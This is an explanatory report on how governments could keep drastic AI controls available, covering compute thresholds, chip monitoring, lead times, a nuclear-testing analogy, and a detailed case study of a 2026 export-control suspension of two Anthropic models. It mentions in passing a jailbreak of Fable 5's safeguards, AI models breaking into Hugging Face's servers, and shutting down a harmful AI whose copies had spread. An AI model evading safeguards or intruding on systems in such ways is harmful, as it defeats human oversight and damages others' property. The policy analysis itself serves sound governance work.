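# Keeping Strict AI Controls Available: The Preparations That Would Let Governments Act Quickly

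## The controls in question and why people want them kept available

Drastic controls on artificial intelligence are government measures that stop or sharply limit the development or use of AI systems. They range from an order to switch off one model to an agreement among states to halt work on more capable systems everywhere. Governments have little experience with any of them, and the more sweeping ones exist only as proposals.

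People who follow AI policy disagree about whether any government should use such a control today. A government's ability to use one, if it decided to, depends first on how companies make and run AI systems.

### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a very large mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, and training finds good values for them. The developer runs the function on an enormous body of text, has it predict each next piece, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an immense number of these steps, the function predicts text very well. A further stage, post-training, uses examples and feedback to turn this predictor into something that follows instructions,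 writes software, or works through long problems.

All this arithmetic runs on AI chips, specialised processors that do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most sit in data centres. No single chip could finish the job in a reasonable time, so developers spread one training run over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results over fast connections. The total number of calculations in the run is its training compute. A law can apply special rules to any run whose training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold.

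Training produces a file containing the final values of all those numbers, which engineers call the weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can use the model. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference.

Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose researchers have drafted plans for a worldwide halt, but the estimate doesn't depend on supporting one. A company that serves millions of customers also needs many chips for inference, because it runs many copies at once. If one copy takes eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500 copies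 at once as soon as training ended.

That difference in scale is the main reason governments would find training easier to restrict than inference. Ten thousand chips fill a large facility, draw power on an industrial scale and cost more than all but a few organisations can afford. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. Eight chips, by contrast, fit in one server. An authority trying to stop a particular model from being trained would therefore have few places to look, while one trying to stop every use of an existing model might have to look almost anywhere.

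The gap widens because model weights are easy to copy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models (those anyone may download) take up around one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit office connection could transfer in a little over two hours. Developers also make many copies in their normal work, because training places the weights on many chips and engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished weights. A government can order a company to delete a model, but nobody has yet found a way to prove to a sceptical outsider that no copy survives. Barnett concludes that it is easiest to act before a dangerous model exists.

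The contrast between training and inference holds for present methods but may not for later ones. Developers already get better answers from some models by letting them run longer on each problem, which shifts part of the capability from training to inference. A model that could do AI research on its own would be especially hard for a government to control, because its owner could make rapid progress through inference alone, without any new training run for an inspector to find.

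### From one model to a worldwide halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that authorities may need to restrict training, post-training or inference, depending on how far AI development has gone. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Drastic controls therefore differ in which activities they restrict, as well as in how disruptive they are.

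Suspending a model restricts inference, meaning the running of a trained model. Most leading developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so an order to a single company can cut off every customer. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with export controls (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Such an order doesn't work on a model whose weights are already public, because people who have downloaded them can keep running it. Unless the order also covers internal use, a developer can stop selling a model and still use it for its own research. This matters because some of the most capable systems never go on sale. In July 2026, for example, AI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts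 AI models. OpenAI described one of them as an internal research prototype and said that it had since deactivated and encrypted it.

A government can stop a training run before the model is finished by ordering the developer to end the job, which runs on chips in one or a few data centres. This is technically simple, but the checkpoints remain, and the developer can resume from the latest one when the order lapses. Until then, somebody has to guard the half-trained weights, which are already a model with some ability. The government also has to know that the run is under way, and without reporting rules or inspectors it might learn this only from the news.

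A national ban above a compute threshold prohibits every developer in the country from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, but leaves smaller runs and all inference alone. The threshold is useful because regulators can measure computation before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is only a rough proxy for danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that there was no technological hurdle to defining such a threshold or to monitoring at the level of the data centre. They gave their lowest grade, reserved for methods without a working prototype, to enforcement through features in the chips themselves.

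To consolidate chips in monitored sites, the government would require all clusters above a certain size to move into registered data centres, where inspectors, cameras or monitoring equipment could check what the chips were doing. This is a heavier measure than a ban on large training runs because it applies regardless of who owns the chips or what they use them for, including universities, cloud companies and firms that have never trained a model of their own. It also makes the ban easier to enforce, because without some knowledge of where the chips are, the government would have to rely on developers to report their own runs above the threshold.

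An international halt extends these controls across borders. MIRI researchers propose that states ban training above a threshold, gather chips into monitored sites, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and check on one another. People could keep using today's models, which Barnett does not regard as catastrophically dangerous. Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on chip production. Only a few dozen advanced plants matter, and a rival state could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a plant had shut down. The moratorium would leave existing chips in place, so it would be more effective the earlier it came. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

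An emergency shutdown does not fit neatly on this scale. It would respond to an AI system already doing harm, either on its own or under an attacker's control, and it might have to happen within hours. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown fairly straightforward if the system runs only in data centres that the authorities can find. If copies had spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut them all down, and the methods they list for further study include cutting off parts of the electrical grid. A government that had no milder measure ready in time could therefore be left with only the most extreme ones.

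Each stricter control requires a government to get cooperation from more parties. A suspension requires it from one company, a ban from every large developer, consolidation from all owners of sizeable clusters, and a halt from rival governments. The controls differ less in the infrastructure they need. Barnett points out that slowing AI development, or requiring certain safety techniques in training, would take largely the same infrastructure as stopping it, because in each case the government has to see what the chips are doing. A government that relied only on legal liability or companies' own safety reports would need much less.

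### Who is asking for the option

The best-known appeal for such tools is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

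The statement's signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

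The statement does not demand a slowdown, though some news reports presented it that way, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), written by CNN reporters. No signatory committed their company to stop or delay anything, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. A few went further in the personal comments accompanying the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that the companies would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

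Critics responded immediately, and The Next Web collected their replies. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, and the signatories ask for an international effort because they share it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies "could just stop". An individual company could, and it may well have more room to slow down than its executives admit, but the general pace would change little if the others carried on. Other critics suspected established companies of seeking rules that would shut out newcomers. The statement contains no proposed rules, so this suspicion will be easier to test once someone drafts some.

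Outside the industry, many Americans support pausing AI development, though how many depends on the question. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, 48% said that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Donald Trump's supported the pause.

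Fewer people support a full stop when they can choose a middle option. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of five other polls from the same year. When Quinnipiac University offered both stopping and slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated", 30% chose to stop and 47% to slow down. CBS News and YouGov left out that condition, and only 12% chose to stop while 43% chose to slow down. These answers are a reasonable guide to public unease but a poor guide to how voters would react to a particular ban with visible drawbacks.

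The US government has rejected calls for a slowdown. President Trump told reporters in September that the country was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Advocates of readiness are therefore arguing for tools that the government does not want to use. They reply that governments change their minds, sometimes within days of a disaster, but that a control cannot take effect until everything it depends on is in place. A president who decided tomorrow to stop a training run would need to know where the chips were, have the legal power to give the order and find officials able to check that the company had obeyed. To stop runs abroad as well, the president would need some way to check that other states had stopped theirs. A government could improvise some of these things in a week, but others might take years.

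## What it takes for a control to be available

A drastic control is available to a government if it would take effect soon enough to do its job once the government decided to use it. A control's lead time is the time from that decision until it takes effect. A government has a control in readiness if it could put it into effect within a known time. Readiness alone does not make a control available, because a control with a known lead time of two years would come too late for a danger with six months' warning.

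Availability is different from legal authority, a promise, a forecast or a call to act. A statute may let a president stop a training run, but the control is still out of reach if no official knows how to find the run. A company's pledge to pause if its model reaches some dangerous ability is a statement of intent, and it is worth little if the company couldn't carry it out. A forecast that governments will one day halt AI development is a claim about their likely behaviour. Someone who thinks a halt very unlikely may still want it to be possible, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A call to use a control now is a policy position, and many supporters of availability reject it.

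The most ambitious version of this capacity is the Off Switch, which MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) describe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher want an actual halt because they expect AI systems much more capable than people to cause human extinction by default, but their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". In its *Summary* of the agenda, MIRI estimates that the infrastructure could take years to build and argues that work could begin before the world agrees that a halt is necessary.

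Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop AI development if it chose to. Few people would object to that ability in the abstract, but the machinery is more contentious because it would give governments lasting power over private computing. Barnett and Scher accept some risk that somebody would abuse it for authoritarian ends. They also allow for smaller versions, including one that works only inside the United States. A government could therefore have a modest control available, such as suspending a single model, and still be far from able to carry out a worldwide halt.

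### Six conditions

A government that wants to use a drastic control must first identify the model, training run, cluster or chip factory it intends to stop. It also needs a way to act on that target, such as an instruction to a company or a feature built into the chips. Finally, it needs legal power, which may come from an ordinary statute or from a standby authority, a power that a legislature enacts in advance for use only when a stated condition arises.

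The remaining conditions concern people. Staff have to gather evidence of the danger, defend the order in court and check that the company has obeyed. The government also needs some assurance that rivals won't race ahead during a stop, or it will hesitate to start or prolong one. Finally, somebody has to decide to act. That decision can't be made in advance, but a government can settle beforehand who will make it and on what evidence. Barnett and Scher list this among the unsolved parts of their design, asking what the chain of command would be and how to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of acting too late.

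*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter list for what it calls a Compute Pause Button: technical limits on chips, traceability of chips and their buyers, and regulation. It compares these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. It also separates setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, using taxation as a model. The tax code sets the rate, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. The paper deliberately does not assume that political will or capable institutions exist, although the lack of either could defeat a control just as the lack of a chip register could.

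The tripod illustrates how requirements compound. If each of six independent conditions had a 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. In practice, some conditions are harder to meet than others, and some controls barely depend on some of them. The table shows how the six conditions apply to the controls. The grades in brackets are the ones Barnett and colleagues gave to technical measures in their inventory, and the other entries are inferences from what each control would involve.

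| Control | Known target | Means of acting | Legal power | Staff with evidence | Assurance about rivals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | The company that serves it | Order to cut off access (structured access: high) | Over one company | Testers who can show the danger | Little | One government |
| Stop a training run | The developer and its data centre | Control at the data centre (high) | Over a model not yet on sale | Inspectors with access to the run | Some, and more as the stop lengthens | One government |
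| Ban training above a compute threshold | Every large cluster (tracking chip shipments: high) | Monitoring of chosen sites (choosing them: medium) | Over all developers | A standing inspectorate | Substantial | One government, probably with its legislature |
| Consolidate chips in monitored sites | All sizeable clusters and their owners | Moving chips to declared sites (medium) | Over private property | Inspectors at every site | Substantial | One government, probably with its legislature |
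| International halt | Chips and chip factories in all major states | Inspections (high), possibly controls in chips (low) | Treaty and national laws | Inspectors whom rival states accept | Essential | Several governments |
| Emergency shutdown | The hardware running the system | Cutting power or connections (no grade) | Emergency powers usable within hours | Specialists on call | Little at first | One official, within hours |

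Of the 35 measures in their inventory, Barnett and colleagues graded 15 high, 12 medium and eight low. A high grade means they saw no technological hurdle. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and espionage all received high grades. The grades cover only technology, so a government could have only highly graded tools and still lack the inspectors, money or legal authority to use them.

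Technical preparation also affects how much AI work a control has to stop. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, for a world in which leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done serious harm. The authorities would deal with the emergency and then monitor AI computing everywhere. If researchers had developed good verification methods by then, approved work could continue. Without such methods, the authorities might have to switch the chips off.

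### Adding up the lead time

Some preparations can be made at the same time, but others cannot start until earlier ones are finished. The lead time is therefore the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path.

Suppose a government wants to enforce a ban on large training runs and has prepared nothing. All the figures here are invented. Passing a law takes 90 days. Officials then spend 180 days finding the chips, and over the same period the new agency spends 120 days hiring. Once both tasks are complete, it takes another 365 days to get inspections working, because the agency has to design procedures, test equipment and arrange access to each site. The lead time is:

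90 + 180 + 365 = 635 days

Faster hiring alone would save no time, because the new staff would still have to wait for the search to finish. A complete chip registry, a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where, would make the search unnecessary but save only 60 days, because hiring would still take 120 days. If officials had instead worked out how to do the inspections beforehand, so that they took 60 days, the total would fall to 330 days. If the law had also been passed in advance, the total would fall to 240 days.

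The delay matters more because the world's AI computing power would keep growing. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts of a tenfold rise in two years. At that rate, computing power would grow about sevenfold in 635 days and a little under threefold in 330. Inspectors who arrived after 635 days would find far more chips than their planners had counted.

How long it would actually take to put a control in place is unknown. In 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed three questions as open: which components a government must build well in advance, which it could improvise, and whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so.

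### A lead time that a government publishes

The United States has kept another unused capability, explosive nuclear testing, on a published timetable for more than thirty years. Its last test was in 1992, and a presidential directive of November 1993 required the Department of Energy to remain able to test again within two to three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the goal is still to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision.

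The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), a report to Congress, gives the detail behind that figure. The department estimated that a fully instrumented test to resolve a complex problem with an existing weapon would take 24 to 36 months, and that tests to develop a new capability would take up to 60 months. A very simple test for political purposes might take as little as six to ten months. Six months is slightly too short if the United States honours the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which the department noted requires 200 days' notice.

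The department also listed the staff and equipment it had. Of 411 key and critical positions, 59 had nobody assigned. About 74 retirees and former employees had agreed to help, though their health was declining and many did not know the current safety rules. The test site had three cranes suitable for lowering a device into the ground. A camera for examining the shafts was on loan to the Atomic Testing Museum in Las Vegas, with the agreement that the site could have it back.

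Readiness rose and fell with funding. In the first years after 1992, officials were confident in the timetable, but reviews later concluded that 36 months was more likely than 24, because experienced people had left. From 2003 Congress paid for new safety analyses, replacement parts and restored instruments, and an underground experiment in July 2006 renewed skills that a full test would need. The department judged that it had regained a solid ability to test within 24 months. Funding peaked that year and then fell, and since the 2010 financial year readiness has had no separate budget.

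Yet the official estimates had held steady or improved between 2009 and 2011. The department attributed this to new assumptions rather than to better equipment or preparation. Its analysts now assumed that the president would declare a national emergency, that the government would waive most of the relevant laws and regulations, and that extra money would be available. These assumptions are reasonable for such a rare event, but they leave some of the slowest work out of the estimates. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study, which found that environmental, health and safety rules affect the response time more than the technical work does. Current policy, which the Biden administration set in 2022, is to be able to test an existing weapon with limited instruments within 36 months, provided the legal barriers can be overcome.

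A presidential announcement may not amount to a decision. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. Five months later Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that assessments were under way but that nobody had yet decided to go ahead, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country had no need to resume explosive tests but acknowledged that the president could choose to, Salem reported in *Wright* (2026).

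The budget also gives outsiders little idea of the country's current readiness. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) records a requested rise of 38% in the research and engineering account, which is one of the accounts that support test readiness. But that account also pays for much else, including weapons design and research on ageing plutonium.

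A nuclear test is easier to carry out than most AI controls. The government owns the site, the weapon and the equipment, so it doesn't have to find or compel an unwilling party. Most of the chips and models that an AI control would affect belong to companies that might resist it. But the reporting requirement for nuclear tests could be applied directly to AI controls. For years Congress required the department to report an estimated lead time, the skills and facilities behind it, and their condition. Federal law still requires the yearly stockpile plan to cover test readiness, under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*. Without such reports, nobody outside the department could have seen that the estimates had improved while actual readiness had not.

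### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general reason for paying to keep a choice open. They considered a planner who could build on wild land but could not restore it afterwards. Claude Henry independently published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

In an example with invented figures, building is worth 10, and the wild land will prove to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The planner will learn which within a year. The land's expected value is 8, so a planner who compared averages today would build. But a planner who waits can build if the land proves worthless, gaining 10, or keep the land if it proves to be worth 16, for an average of 13. Even if the delay reduces that by 1, waiting is better by 2. Waiting is better because construction is permanent and the planner expects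 to learn something useful before having to choose, so the result holds even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk.

AI policy plausibly has both features. Governments will know more about the dangers in a few years than they do now, and some opportunities for control are lost for good, for instance when a developer publishes a model's weights. A government that has prepared a control can wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use it.

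Whether preparation is worth its price depends on the odds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that preparing a control costs 2 and that the control, if it works, avoids a loss of 100. Preparation raises the chance that it works from 0.2 to 0.7. If *p* is the chance that the government will ever need the control, preparation pays when:

*p* × (0.7 − 0.2) × 100 > 2, which means *p* > 0.04

Someone who is 95% sure that the control will never be necessary should therefore still pay for it.

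The result depends on inputs that nobody knows. If preparation raised the chance of success only from 0.2 to 0.3, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of need exceeded 20%. If a ready control also brought an expected loss of 3 from mistaken or abusive use, which is the concern behind the objection that readiness invites use, the original threshold would rise from 4% to 10%. People disagree even more about the loss of 100, since some would replace it with human extinction and others with a few bad months for one industry. The calculation does not settle whether to prepare, but it helps people who disagree find out which input they disagree about.

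Preparing can also close off other choices. A government that gathered the country's large clusters into a few registered sites would find them hard to disperse again, and whoever seized those sites would control much of the country's AI. A rival that saw controls coming might hurry to build a chip industry beyond their reach. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to such steps as well as to inaction, so it favours preparations that a later government could easily abandon, such as draft laws, trained inspectors and tested procedures. But some of the slowest preparations, including new chip features, are also among the hardest to reverse. For those, a government has to weigh the risk of starting too late against the risk of committing too soon.

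### Why drafts matter in a crisis

Preparation also influences which control a government would choose. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that public problems, policy proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Major change becomes possible when the three come together during what he called a policy window, which a crisis or a change of government may open. These windows close quickly, so officials tend to adopt proposals that specialists worked out long before.

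Kingdon based the theory on interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) offers some support. He found that earthquakes, which had an organised community of experts, led to more focused policy debate in Congress than hurricanes, which had none. The USA PATRIOT Act is a familiar example. It became law within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought earlier.

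This evidence is suggestive, but much of it consists of case studies that start with a law that passed and trace its origins, so researchers are less likely to notice drafts that nobody used after a disaster. The PATRIOT Act also shows a drawback of having drafts ready, since a government in a hurry may enact whatever is available, whether or not it suits the emergency.

Barnett and colleagues think an emergency may, unfortunately, be necessary before governments take a halt seriously. Barnett and Scher want governments to plan for that moment so that they adopt lasting solutions instead of shallow patches. Barnett and Scher also observe that evidence of AI risk that convinces some people does not move others at all. The same accident could therefore open a policy window in one country but not in another. MIRI adds that there may be no warning before a calamity, in which case a government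 would have only the controls it had already prepared.

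## The suspension of two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model that the public was already using, the first time it had used them for that purpose. The case is a test of the six conditions on the mildest of the drastic controls, the suspension of a single model. The order took effect within hours, but the government had not worked out how to justify such an order, limit it to the people it wanted to exclude, or end it.

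### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Several calls between officials and Dario Amodei followed.

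At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A person close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

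Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Checking would have been difficult even with more notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that many people reach a model through other companies' software, which passes their requests on automatically. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know the nationality of its customers and of its customers' users.

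The control's lead time was a few hours, and the models were off about a day after Jassy's reported warning. Restoring them took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and the company trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests.

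On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The law firm represented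 a customer suing over the order, so its criticism of the terms is partisan, but it quotes the letter directly.

### Two accounts of the danger

According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could be used by military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

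Anthropic gave a different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. When the company later tested that claim, every model it tried, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

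These accounts disagree mainly about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Nolan, Politico reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, so he may have refused a request that he thought had no good basis.

The public evidence on that question favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter. Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws, but said that Amazon had not got Fable 5 to do anything that rival models couldn't do. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both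 the old and the new safeguards and judged them extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the reason for suspending the model is less clear.

The government may have known more than it disclosed. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. The department has not published the evaluation, so nobody outside the government can check his account.

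In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Amodei had called for something similar in an essay two days before the order.

### A power designed for shipments

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute for controlling goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under the regulations that BIS administers, it can write privately to one company and require a licence for a transaction that did not need one before. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally require.

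BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop US companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes. It has often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters suit this purpose because the bureau can use them to stop a shipment before it leaves without alerting the buyer.

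The Anthropic letter was far broader. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in named countries, yet required a licence for every foreign person in the world. He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds. It adds that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights, as a controlled item.

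The weakest part of the legal case is the idea that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sees only answers has not received the technology. BIS itself published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such use under the law, which suggests that members thought the law did not already cover it.

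On the other side, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. The department could also point to distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The Harvard essay replies that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

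The department never published the letter, so for four days lawyers had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published a leaked copy on 16 June, which showed which provisions Lutnick had cited but left unclear whether he meant to restrict online use. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the letter defined the restricted act partly as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States". Anthropic evidently took this to include online use. Officials then spent more than two weeks negotiating the return of online access, so they seem to have accepted the company's reading.

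### What was ready and what was missing

The suspension was quick because several conditions were already in place. The target was a named product from one company, which could cut off access from its own systems. The government already had a legal power to use, and although its reach was doubtful, Lutnick's warning of criminal and civil penalties made it risky to ignore. Few people had to approve the decision. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Assurance about rivals hardly mattered, because the stop was short and competing models stayed on sale.

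The government also had CAISI, which could check Anthropic's new classifier, so officials did not have to either take the company's word or keep the model off. But CAISI's part in the original decision is unclear. When the committee asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job.

The government had no public standard for deciding when a jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If it is right, a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would remove every frontier model from the market. Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, he said, Boeing knows the reason and what it must do to fly again. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.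 It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale would help officials decide when to order a recall, but companies that sell AI models would have written it.

Written evidence was also missing. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick which tests he had relied on and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, accepts that the models' abilities are real and that an export control can buy some time. But he objects that the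 government published no threshold or technical finding and offered no way to contest the order.

The government had no practical way to limit the order to foreign adversaries, so it also cut off American companies and allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The approved list of 26 June was more precise, but it came two weeks later and still left out most users. A company that already held verified records of its main customers could have applied such a list much sooner.

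Finally, there was no procedure for appealing the controls or getting them lifted. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler defended the episode as a step towards objective, government-wide standards (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026). A Commerce spokesman stressed that the department had resolved its concerns quickly.

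These gaps may make the next use harder. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", and politicians in Britain and France called for AI systems that Washington could not switch off. If the two countries build such systems, a future US order will reach fewer users. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. The June order began with information that a company had volunteered, and that source seems hard to replace. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raises a different objection, that any later administration can now use the same tool without having to show actual harm.

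### A request to OpenAI

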